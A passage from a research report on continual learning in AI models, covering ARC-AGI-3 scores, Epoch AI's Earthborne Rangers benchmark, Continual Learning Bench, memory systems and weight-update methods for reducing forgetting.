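| GPT-6 (Astra) | 2 September | 99.95% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 97.46% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 97.72% | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 99.09% | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 (Astra) | 17 November | 100% | 70.3% | 100% |

Where both figures are available, the listed score matches the Provider Adapter result. Fable's 97.72% is well above its Standard score, so it presumably also comes from the Provider Adapter, and Gemini 4 Carbon's score likely does too. The harness also changes the ranking. GPT-6.2 is ahead of Fable on the list, but Fable leads by about 11 points when both must rely on their own notes.

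### Small and open models

Most smaller models on the list score far lower. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an October model from a Chinese company, scored 5.81%, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%. A few models fall in between, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35%.

Some of the low scorers did well on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier test with fixed puzzles. Inkling 2 Small solved 81.7% and DeepSeek's model solved 78.1%. Finding a rule in examples that someone else chose seems easier for them than finding one by exploring. But if the foundation tested these models only with the Standard harness, part of the gap between them and the leaders comes from the software.

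The foundation's competition shows how much a better harness can do for an open model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights. Frieder compressed the model to run on a single graphics card without internet access. The agents try a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which remain available when the context fills up. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal.

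These teams had months to design software for this type of game. The foundation warns that such preparation may not carry over to anything else. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. One harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games in July. However, if the first model scored below 80 on a game, the researchers reran that game with the second and kept the better result.

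### What produced the jump

Better memory between moves explains most of the final rise in scores, from 50–81% to nearly 100%. It can't explain the earlier rise, so the models themselves must have become much better at these games. In March, the best model scored 0.50% with a simple harness that carried its whole reply to the next turn. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the Standard harness, which also limits a model to the notes it chooses to keep.

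One possible reason is that companies trained them on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its older puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard number codes for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark's name. A company could use a model to invent and solve thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, then train on the solutions. The private games have different mechanics from the public ones, which makes memorisation difficult, but they share the same grid, controls and level structure. ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't address whether OpenAI trained the model this way.

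The other possibility is that the models became better at learning games in general, and results on unrelated games support this. Epoch AI's staff page *Benjamin Ou* summarises tests on the computer card game Slay the Spire. Within months, the best models went from barely winning at the easiest setting to winning over 90% of the time. At the hardest setting, they won up to 20% of the time. Scores on a board game, described below, also rose sharply with GPT-6 Astra. So general ability probably explains a good part of the improvement, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much training on lookalike games added.

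If companies did train on many such games, they used an existing form of meta-learning, and it worked on new games of the same type. That would support Amodei's expectation that broad training produces fast learners, but only for the kinds of tasks the training covered. For example, a model trained on thousands of grid games might learn the rules of an accounts office no faster than a model without that training.

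ARC-AGI-3 is also a much simpler environment than an office. Its games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Each game has a fixed goal, and most players who reach it do so in a few minutes. Players learn from one level to the next, but they don't have to remember what they learned from one day to the next.

### Ten attempts at an obscure board game

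The research group Epoch AI designed EBR-bench, a test that gives the player much more time to improve. A model repeatedly plays the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch chose the game because it is fairly obscure and consists mostly of text on cards. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, and there are 21 objectives.

The model receives the rulebook, unlike in ARC-AGI-3, but it has to find out for itself which objectives count and which strategies work. It can keep a folder of notes, which matters because the context fills up several times in each playthrough and the harness replaces it with a summary. In the current version, the model plays ten times and only the last two playthroughs count, so it can use the first eight to experiment.

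Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) presented the first results on 1 July. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played up to 30 times each, and their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an expert's 20 objectives. Newer models did somewhat better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher. Epoch guessed that the newer models would beat many beginners on a first playthrough. Those first scores alone could give the false impression that the models were learning the game.

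The recordings suggest why practice didn't help. When an enemy hurts a player, the player loses cards from a deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round, so they got fewer than eight rounds a day. They kept making the same mistake across playthroughs.

The models also experimented too little. Players build their own decks, and the best deck may let a player complete twice as many objectives as the worst. Even a coarse classification gives 32 types of deck, yet the models chose the same type in at least half of their practice games, and in some cases in all of them. Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as some older models did.

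Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice that an experienced player could think of, which raised their scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions had a larger effect. So the models had trouble both discovering good strategies and carrying out strategies explained to them.

### Measuring the gain from practice

At the end of July, Epoch introduced what it calls the ablated learning score, a version of the learning gain defined at the start of this report. It compares two separate runs by the same model:

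learning score = (best of the last 2 playthroughs out of 10) − (best of 2 playthroughs without practice)

In the shorter run, the model is told that both playthroughs count and that it should score as highly as possible from the start. Both runs use the better of two results, so the practised model does not gain just from having more chances to be lucky. The learning score is the difference between the results with and without practice. A model that achieves 12 objectives after practice and 10 without it therefore has a learning score of 2, while a model that improves from 4 to 9 has a learning score of 5 despite its lower final result.

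The shorter run being subtracted can still include some learning, since a model can learn something in its first playthrough and use it in the second. A very strong model also can't show much gain. If it achieves 19 objectives without practice, its learning score can't be higher than 2.

According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the first learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained 2 to 3. Epoch attributes the improvement to better notes. The models' weights didn't change between playthroughs, so whatever they learned had to be in their notes and summaries.

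A gain of 5 objectives is almost a quarter of the maximum and hard to dismiss as noise. The smaller gains are less certain. Epoch published them without error ranges, and in September it cut the number of runs in its larger experiments from ten to five. In August it made the instructions about finding the objectives clearer, which may have led the models to experiment better. Changing only when the harness summarises a model's context can affect scores as much as practice does. With earlier summaries, GPT-5.5 scored about 3 objectives higher, while Claude Fable 5 scored about 2.5 lower.

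### The human players and the banned card

Epoch recruited 15 people from its researchers' personal and professional networks and tested them between 15 July and 15 August. Some had played Earthborne Rangers before. They used a text version of the game much like the one the models saw. Epoch paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for achieving 10 or more objectives, a score it labelled "better than AI" at the time, and a 50% bonus for 15 or more. Two people dropped out early, which left 13 results. The best player achieved all 21 objectives.

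People can't forget their earlier playthroughs, so Epoch measured human learning differently, by subtracting the better of each person's first two scores from the better of their final two. This could exaggerate human learning, because people knew that their early playthroughs didn't count and might not have tried hard, but Epoch reviewed the recordings and found that they had made an earnest effort. The human and AI learning scores still aren't directly comparable, and 13 people from the researchers' own circles can't represent the general public.

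GPT-6 Astra's results changed abruptly in September, when it achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one card that let it avoid most of the game's difficulties with fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card but hadn't taken full advantage of it. Epoch removed the card to measure broad skill rather than the discovery of a single trick. It checked that several other leading models scored about the same without the card, so their older results should remain comparable.

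The ban makes the comparison with people less even, since the best human player had used the same trick. It also removed a legitimate shortcut that a learner might deserve credit for finding. But the perfect scores don't by themselves show that Astra learned from practice. It may have recognised the card's power while reading the rules, in which case its first score would already have been high, or it may have learned this from several failed playthroughs. Only a comparison with unpractised runs could distinguish these possibilities.

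Since Astra's release, Epoch has found that frontier models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human. These scores are well above those of July's models, but they reflect both what the models knew at the start and what they learned from practice.

### The outside audit

Epoch paid Generality Labs, an organisation that audits benchmarks, to review the first version of the test in July. The auditors praised the game as a test but were less sure that it measured continual learning, and they thought the setup kept models from performing as well as they could. They also found a bug in the game's software, which Epoch fixed on 27 August, after the human tests ended.

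The auditors noted that a model could carry lessons forward only through its notes and the summaries of its context, and suggested switching these off to measure their effect. Epoch considered this impractical because the context fills up several times in each playthrough. It instead offered the learning score as an approximation, since a run of two playthroughs has far fewer notes and summaries than a run of ten.

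Agents often left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. The auditors proposed making the agents reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before each summary. Epoch declined both because it regards keeping good notes and coping with summaries as part of the ability it wants to measure. It tried giving models 18 playthroughs instead of ten, but dropped this in September after finding that the extra practice cost a lot and had little effect.

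Epoch also chose not to use the same summarising method for every model, although it found the argument for doing so compelling. It preferred to test each model the way customers would probably use it, with its own company's method. A difference between two models' learning scores may therefore come partly from their summarising software.

Epoch accepts that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the most that models could learn. A harness that made them tidy their notes might produce larger gains. Epoch's version may be more realistic for an office that buys an assistant and just starts using it, because nobody there will reorganise the assistant's notes.

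## Tests on sequences of related work tasks

Epoch AI measured learning in its board game by comparing practised runs with unpractised ones. Researchers can measure learning across a sequence of jobs in the same way. They can run a system through the sequence twice, once with its history kept and once with its memory wiped after each job, and subtract the second score from the first.

A sequence of tasks that tests learning has to contain recurring rules that a model can't already know, and the system has to get enough feedback to discover them. Stringing together questions from an existing benchmark wouldn't work. In Snorkel AI's talk *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, gives the example of a mathematics competition, where solving the first problem hardly helps with the second because the two have nothing in common.

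### A database with odd names

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six such sequences, with 301 jobs in total. Two or three specialists reviewed each sequence to check that the work was realistic and that experience should help. Dou's *CL-bench*, which tests learning from invented documents, is a different benchmark with nearly the same abbreviation.

In one sequence, the system answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews. The researchers changed the names so that general knowledge would be little help. Reviews of electronics are in a table named g2_reviews, where a column named vrf records whether the reviewer bought the product. Prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores

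r = 1 − (queries used)/15

and a wrong one scores zero. To count the verified purchases of electronics, a system that remembers the names needs one query and scores 0.93. A system that starts afresh needs two or three.

After question 20, the researchers migrate the database, which makes some of this knowledge stale. Electronics get a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays. Review dates for musical instruments move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old timestamps disappear. One table gets the suffix "_legacy" and loses some of its rows, and a new table replaces it. The harness notifies the model of the migration, but the model has to work out which of its knowledge still holds. A query on the old price column still runs, so it may return a wrong answer without an error.

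### How much of the possible gain

With its whole history in its context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.375 per question. It averaged 0.163 when the researchers reset it before each question, so its learning gain was 0.212. Raw gains can't be compared across sequences, because the poker score, for example, is the average profit per hand. Asawa and his co-authors therefore divide the gain by the most that the system could have gained:

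normalised gain = (r_history − r_reset) / (r_max − r_reset)

Here r_history and r_reset are the average scores with and without history, and r_max is the highest possible score, which is 1 for the database. The result for the database is 0.212/0.837, or about 25%. The same calculation with the totals that Asawa and colleagues report gives very different results for the six sequences.

| Sequence | Jobs | What a system can learn | Normalised gain, Sonnet 4.6 with full history |
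|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts for a furniture retailer | 12 | How demand grows for each type of product and city | 71% |
| Database questions | 40 | Names, units and layout | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels are in use, even when silent | 24% |
| Bug fixes in two Python projects | 19 | Where the code and tests are | 23% |
| Survival estimates for a fictional disease | 20 | Which traits predict survival across five studies | 7% |
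| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three types of opponent | 3% |

The average is 25.4%, the highest of the twelve systems tested. It would be 16% without the sales forecasts. The gains in poker and the survival estimates are too small to distinguish reliably from chance. An expert who knew the poker opponents' habits would win about 9.5 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). Sonnet won 2.8 with its history and 2.6 without it.

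But no learner could reach 100%. A perfect score on the database requires answering every question, including the first, without any exploratory queries. A perfect score on radio monitoring requires reporting every channel from the first scan, although some transmitters stay almost entirely silent until much later. So Sonnet learned more than 25.4% of what it could have learned. Snorkel AI, which hosts the benchmark, says it is working on human scores for some of the tasks, which would give a better standard.

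The gains are also less precise than they look. The researchers ran most systems five times with their history but only once without it, and the margins of error leave out chance variation in the single run. On the bug fixes, GPT-5.4's total score without history ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 depending on the harness, a spread larger than many of the gains.

### Full history and dedicated memory

The simplest method that Asawa and colleagues compared is to keep the full history, so the accounts assistant would have every past invoice and correction in its context. With a notepad, the model writes and updates its own notes, and the harness puts them at the start of the next step. Mem0 extracts facts from each step and retrieves the ten most relevant ones for the next, such as facts about the supplier on the current invoice. ACE keeps a playbook of general lessons and revises it after each job. The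 researchers also tested two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which use compaction when the conversation gets long.

| Method | Normalised gain, GPT-5.4 | Normalised gain, Sonnet 4.6 | Cost of a full run with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1% | 25.4% | $18.40 |
| Mem0 | 20.2% | – | $18.30 |
| Codex or Claude Code | 14.6% | 23.9% | $27.20 |
| ACE | 8.6% | – | $62.80 |
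| Notepad | 7.8% | 18.2% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. This is clearly true of ACE, which cost over three times as much as the full history and gained less than half as much. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched the full history and did better on the database questions. Claude Code did best on those questions, with a gain of 43.6%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than the full history, though the margins of error overlap.

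Memory can also hurt performance. Sonnet won about 317 big blinds over the 120 poker hands when it remembered nothing between hands, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. On the sales forecasts, however, the same notepad gave it the largest gain of any system.

### Retaining and adapting

The researchers divide each system's total gain into retention and adaptation. Retention is the gain on the first job after conditions change, such as question 21 in the database, when the system has only earlier experience to use. Adaptation is the gain on all the other jobs, where the system has already had feedback under the new conditions. Sonnet with a notepad retained the most but adapted less well. Claude Code and Sonnet with its full history adapted fastest. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its full history, gained almost nothing from retention, so most of what they learned helped only until conditions changed.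 This division is rough because few jobs measure retention. In the database sequence, only question 21 does, since a system has no history at question 1.

The logs show a model overreacting to recent results. In the sales sequence, the system forecasts five years of demand each year and then receives a single overall score. After a score of 0.945, the model inferred that it had forecast too many king-size beds in New York, and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. After the next score, 0.936, it inferred that it had forecast too few, and predicted growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580 beds in 2040. AI Engineer's *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026), a write-up of another talk by Asawa, points out that the score may not show whether a forecast was too high or too low. The model was treating its own guesses as feedback. Both scores were high, so the mistake did little harm here, but an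 assistant that rewrote the timber rule after every returned invoice would be hard to work with.

Other systems failed to use what they had learned. In the survival sequence, each study measures only some of the relevant traits, so a system has to use earlier studies to estimate survival for many of the 36 patient groups. At study 15, a model with a notepad classified 28 of the groups as coming from "a different study schema" and gave them all the same survival figures. It scored 0.005, against an average maximum of 0.162. In the database task, systems often kept early false beliefs even after they had been marked wrong. Asawa suspects, as an intuition rather than a finding, that written notes can make this worse because a model may be confident in its existing notes and less likely to edit them.

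### Newer models

The models in these tests came out between December 2025 and April 2026. On 25 November, Snorkel AI's live leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed only the original twelve systems and had no scores for Claude Fable, Opus 5 or GPT-6.

Its figures also differ from those in the paper. Sonnet's gain with full history is 24.1% instead of 25.4%, which ties it with Claude Code. The gain for GPT-5.4 with a notepad is 15.6%, twice the paper's 7.8%. Each system's cost is almost identical in both sources, and the scores on the radio task match to three decimal places, so probably the runs are the same and the scoring or averaging method has changed. Snorkel AI doesn't explain the differences.

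In October, Xiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning*, published results for somewhat newer models on the same six sequences:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 19.1% | 29.9% | 23.4% |
| The five most similar past jobs, unedited | 16.5% | 26.8% | 19.0% |
| Mem0 | 10.3% | 22.0% | 9.2% |
| ACE | 4.2% | 8.8% | 3.6% |
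| Notes revised after use | 21.7% | 31.7% | 23.3% |

GPT-5.5 gained more than any system in the original paper, but Opus 4.8 did no better than the 19.5% that Asawa and colleagues reported for Opus 4.7. Small differences between the two studies mean little, because Xiao and colleagues ran the models at a higher reasoning setting.

The method in the second row helps explain why dedicated memory often loses. Like Mem0, it gives the model only a selection from its past, but it keeps the original records instead of extracting facts from them. It beat Mem0 with all three models. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from turning experience into notes, and less from leaving some of it out.

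Xiao and colleagues' own method, in the last row, is meant to repair bad notes. Suppose a model sorts numbers in descending order and writes down "put larger numbers first". If the next job asks for ascending order, that note will mislead it. An ordinary memory system might add a second note and leave the first in place. In the new method, a second agent checks each note the model used against the result, goes back to the job the note came from, and rewrites the note as "larger first only if descending". On these six sequences, the method scored about two percentage points higher than full history with two models and no higher with the third. Across this and two other benchmarks, its average gain was 24.0%, compared with 16.4% for full history.

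*SCLATE* (2026) reports better results for memory systems. In a test of 346 rounds with ten models, every memory system scored higher than no memory. Adding a separate memory system to the one built into the harness lowered the score in only 11 of 50 cases.

### Choosing which experience to use

How much memory helps depends on how the tasks are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls this by building some sequences so that later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. It compares these with sequences that offer no such guarantee. In an accounting version of a controlled sequence, the assistant might code invoices, then reconcile a supplier's statement, then prepare a tax return that needs both. The controlled sequences separated good memory designs from bad ones much more clearly. In the uncontrolled sequences, memory often helped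 little and sometimes made results worse. A low gain on loosely related tasks may therefore mean only that the earlier tasks contained little that later ones could use.

Useful experience can hinder a system that retrieves it for the wrong task. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that storing experience outside the weights doesn't remove the conflict between old and new knowledge, because old and new memories compete for space in a limited context.

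In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, a code-repair agent that drew on one shared memory for every type of bug did slightly worse on average than an agent that never updated its memory. Storing skills by type of bug and retrieving only those for the current type worked better than either approach. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) finds a larger effect in newer models. With all experience in one context, the gain over having no history was −0.03 for Opus 5 and 0.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the system directed experience to separate contexts, the gains rose to 0.27 and 0.38. Full history did best in most of Asawa's tests, but each of those sequences contained only one kind of work.

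### Long jobs and saved time

*EdgeBench* (2026), from a research team at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, measures learning within a single long job. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, software, mathematical proofs and professional documents, and a model can work on each for at least 12 hours. It tests its own work as it goes, and it can submit versions to a separate grader for feedback. The average of the best scores so far follows a smooth curve:

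S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and β is how steeply it climbs. A best score can never fall, however, so it would rise even if a model only made random attempts.

To test whether experience adds anything beyond extra chances, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. In one, it worked continuously. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, starting from scratch each time, and only the best result counted. Continuous work scored 43.0 and the restarts scored 36.1. Experience therefore helped, but not all of the 6.9-point difference came from learning, because the continuous run also kept its unfinished work, while each restart had to rebuild everything within two hours. In a separate test on 42 tasks, expanding the context from 200,000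 tokens to a million raised the score by 4 to 6 points, although the model could save files in both cases.

*EdgeBench* also reports that models' learning speed doubles about every three months. It measures learning speed by how much models improve in two hours on 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same. Equal first scores don't fully separate learning from skill, since a better programmer will also fix more in two hours.

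Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested whether experience carries over to a new task. Their agents had 30 minutes to build a statistical model for each of several related datasets, either with the history and files from earlier datasets or with a clean start. A quarter of the way through, the agents with a history led by an average of 24 points out of 100, but by the deadline they led by only 1.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still finished 7.6 points higher with its history, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly lower with theirs. Experience mostly helped the agents produce a first working solution sooner. Stronger models also had less room to improve their final scores, because they did well from a clean start. Most of these comparisons use a single pair of runs.

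The evidence for better final work is weaker than the evidence for saved time. Saving time is valuable, especially when each attempt is expensive, but an office that wants its assistant to stop making a certain mistake needs the work itself to improve. On *Continual Learning Exam*, which has 120 professional jobs with five levels each, Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 47.7% of levels. Detailed feedback and a second attempt raised the typical system's completion rate by 5.3 percentage points, but this improvement was on the same assignment, so it doesn't show that the feedback helps with the next one.

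*Continual Learning Bench*, *EdgeBench* and *AgentCL* measure different things, but all three find that systems with frozen weights can benefit from relevant experience, and that how much they benefit depends heavily on how they keep and use it. *EdgeBench* and *Continual Learning Bench* both suggest that a model does better with more of its original history in the context, at least while that history fits.

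### Longer sequences

The longest sequence in *Continual Learning Bench* has 120 jobs, fewer than a clerk handles in a week, and most have 40 or fewer. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (Bajaj, 2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models on a sequence of 174 questions about a single Formula 1 database. On the last 40 questions, one model, Luna, used about one query per question with its full history and about five without it. The history improved its accuracy much less, from about 66 to 74 correct answers out of 174.

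Bajaj argues that short tests underestimate learning because the reduction in queries was largest at the end. But Luna used only about one query per question almost from the start. The gap between Luna and the copy without a history widened mainly because the copy used more queries on the later questions, which may have been harder.

The evidence on cost is stronger. Luna's context grew from about 4,000 tokens to 95,000, and the full run cost $9.92, compared with about $4.50 when it started each question with a fresh context. Compaction kept the context to about 26,000 tokens, and Luna still made nearly as few queries, but the cost rose to $12.73, partly because writing summaries took extra calls. At the rate Luna's context grew without compaction, a million-token context would fill after about 1,900 questions, or in less than two months at an office with 50 such questions a day.

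None of these tests shows what happens once the system has to discard or compress some of its history, or whether a false belief from the first week still causes mistakes in the tenth. Asawa asks whether plain context would get worse over hundreds or thousands of jobs, and whether weight updates would then do better. He expects easy improvements from context and notes for another year or two, but thinks lasting progress will come from systems that change their weights. He would train models from scratch, starting with a meta-learning stage. His benchmark can't yet test these ideas, because all twelve systems on it have frozen weights.

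## Experiments that update a model's weights after training

Asawa favours storing learning in a model's weights, and one reason to do so is cost. An assistant that keeps the firm's rules in its context has to reread them for every invoice, and the firm pays for those tokens each time. A rule in the weights takes up no context and needs no retrieval. Training might also build skills that are hard to write down as notes. In the coin-flip experiments by Genewein and colleagues, training taught a network something that no prompt could fully convey.

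The main danger is that an update damages something the model had already learned. Most experiments therefore measure both how well a model learns the new material and how much of the old it keeps.

### How training on a new task damages an old one

Suppose a model has two weights and predicts a number as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. After it learns an old task, in which the input (1, 1) should give 2, both weights are 1. In a new task, the input (1, 0) should give 3. The model predicts 1, so its error is −2. A training step changes the weights by −α × error × input, where α is the step size, or learning rate. With α = 1, the step raises w₁ from 1 to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The model now outputs the correct number for the new task, but it outputs 4 instead of 2 for the old one.

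For a model of this kind, a step on a new example changes the old prediction by

−α · (error on the new example) · (x_old · x_new)

The last factor measures how much the two inputs overlap. If they share nothing, the old answer stays the same.

Setting w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would have given the right answer on both tasks. Training did not find these weights because nothing in the new example penalised a change to the old answer. Replay adds that penalty by mixing old examples into the new training data. In a six-task sequence in *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a language model kept 84.8% of its recall of the first task when half of each later task's training material came from earlier tasks, compared with 19.3% without replay. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that replay can help even when old pretraining data makes up only 1% of the training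 material.

Replay takes more compute as the number of old tasks grows, and the original data may be unavailable. Elastic weight consolidation, an alternative from 2017, estimates how important each weight was to earlier tasks and penalizes changes to the important ones.

Language models can also generate replacements for the missing data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn: adding, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition. With ordinary training, it completely lost each earlier task. When it first generated examples of the old tasks and then trained on them alongside the new ones, it forgot nothing. They then taught a billion-weight Llama model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Given only the marker that begins a text, the original model produced passages resembling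 its pretraining data. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on these passages removed almost all the forgetting.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to the weights a model uses to score each possible next token. Every training step pushes the scores of tokens that don't appear slightly lower, and Adam, a widely used training algorithm, turns these small but constant pushes into full-sized changes. An assistant trained only on invoices would gradually become less likely to use words that invoices never contain. A one-line change to the algorithm removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion weights. Repairing the same weights after training recovered less than 5%.

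### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for long enough can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn new tasks. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed this with photographs and reinforcement learning. The networks learned less and less from each new task, until they did no better than a network with very few layers. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), describes a sequence of thousands of tasks.

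The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, combines ordinary training with regular resets. As the network trains, the algorithm gives new random weights to a few units that contribute little, so some fresh units are always available for learning. Sutton, a coauthor of the paper, includes the same idea in his plan for agents that learn continually.

It isn't clear how much this matters for language models. Lampinen points out in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that standard techniques such as weight decay, which keeps weights from growing large, already reduce the problem. Some researchers think that abrupt switches between tasks exaggerate it. But most of the language-model experiments described below teach no more than about twenty tasks or facts in a row, so they could easily miss a loss that builds up over thousands.

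### The effects of size and pretraining

*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises several earlier studies in which pretrained models forgot less than models trained from scratch, and larger models forgot less than smaller ones. Larger models may forget less because they represent different inputs with less overlap, which would make x_old · x_new smaller in the two-weight example. *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) adds that pretraining reduces forgetting less when the new tasks are very different from each other. A pretrained image network lost only about 7 percentage points on a sequence of similar tasks but forgot more on a varied sequence, and an office assistant's tasks would also be fairly varied.

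Marek and colleagues argue that size matters because a model needs spare capacity. They took small models of the same size, pretrained on different amounts of mostly English text, and fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without losing English. One trained on 17,000 tokens per weight had little spare capacity, and each improvement in its Spanish made its English worse. Small models are cheap to run, and companies train some of them on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight to make them good for their size, which may also make them the hardest to update.

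### Eight methods on the same model

Studies of continual learning often test one method on tasks that suit it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), a study led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, compares eight methods on one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. Each method goes through a series of stages, with about 500 examples to learn from at each. After each stage, the researchers test the model on all the stages, including those still to come.

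Four of the methods update all the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the correct answers. Self-distillation trains it to match a "teacher" model's next-token probabilities. In this study, the teacher is the model as it was after the previous stage, so the new version stays close to the old one. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model answer each question eight times and makes the answers that score above the average of the eight more likely. SDPO, as this study uses the name, makes the model's higher-scoring answers more likely relative to its lower-scoring ones.

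Two methods change only the text the model reads. GEPA has a language model examine what went wrong and rewrite the instructions, then keeps the versions that score best. ACE maintains the playbook described in the previous section. The last two methods compress material. Cartridges generates 8,192 conversations about the material and uses them to train a small block of stored values. The unchanged model loads this block, which is equivalent to 2,048 tokens, in place of the full text. In-place test-time training makes temporary weight changes for each input.

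The study uses two measures of how stages affect each other:

backward transfer = average of (final score on a task − score right after learning it), over all tasks but the last

forward transfer = average of (score just before learning a task − original model's score on it), over all tasks but the first

Suppose the accounts assistant learns invoices, then bank statements, then payroll, with these made-up scores:

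| | Invoices | Bank statements | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| After learning invoices | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| After learning bank statements | 70% | 75% | 30% |
| After learning payroll | 60% | 65% | 70% |

The assistant's score on invoices fell from 80% to 60% and its score on bank statements fell from 75% to 65%, so backward transfer is (−20 − 10)/2 = −15 points. Its score on bank statements rose from 30% to 40% before it trained on them, and its score on payroll rose from 20% to 30% before it trained on payroll, so forward transfer is +10 points. This assistant forgets some of what it learned, but training on each task also improves its starting score on the next. A clerk should have positive forward transfer and forget little of the earlier tasks.

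#### New domains

The model first learned to call software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then about biology. Self-distillation was the only method that finished at or above the original model's score on all three. GEPA improved the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared after the biology stage, because the instructions that helped with finance had changed. The compression methods learned little, even though they had the advantage of training on the material from all stages so far, while the other methods used only the current stage's.

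Some of the measured forgetting may have been only a failure to use the right answer format. Each task required its own format, and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero. A model that had learned to put biology answers in special tags could therefore lose points on finance questions it still knew how to answer.

#### Changed facts

For the second setting, the researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and collected facts that had changed. They tested the model on 50 changed facts from each period and on 50 that had stayed the same. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, but it chose its instructions by how well they scored on similar questions. Self-distillation appeared to seriously damage the model, as its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1.

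Most of that damage disappeared when the researchers removed edits that only changed formatting or wording and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. On the cleaned data, supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation didn't make the model worse on unchanged facts, but they didn't teach it the changed ones either. GRPO and SDPO scored about 0.22 on changed facts in the last period, compared with 0.17 for the original model. However, the study lists its test facts separately from its 500 training facts. If the two sets don't overlap, training can't have taught the model the tested facts, and the gains would come from better guesses or formatting.

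#### Gradual drift

In the third setting, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their share prices would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on one year at a time, from 2015 to 2020. GRPO got worse on both past and future years, probably because share prices are so noisy that it often rewarded the wrong reasoning. Self-distillation's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, and the study's claim that distillation handles slow change well is based on this result. But when accuracy reached that level, 2020 was the only future year left to test, with 50 reports. The model therefore got about 31 predictions right, and random guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time.

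#### Accumulated agent state

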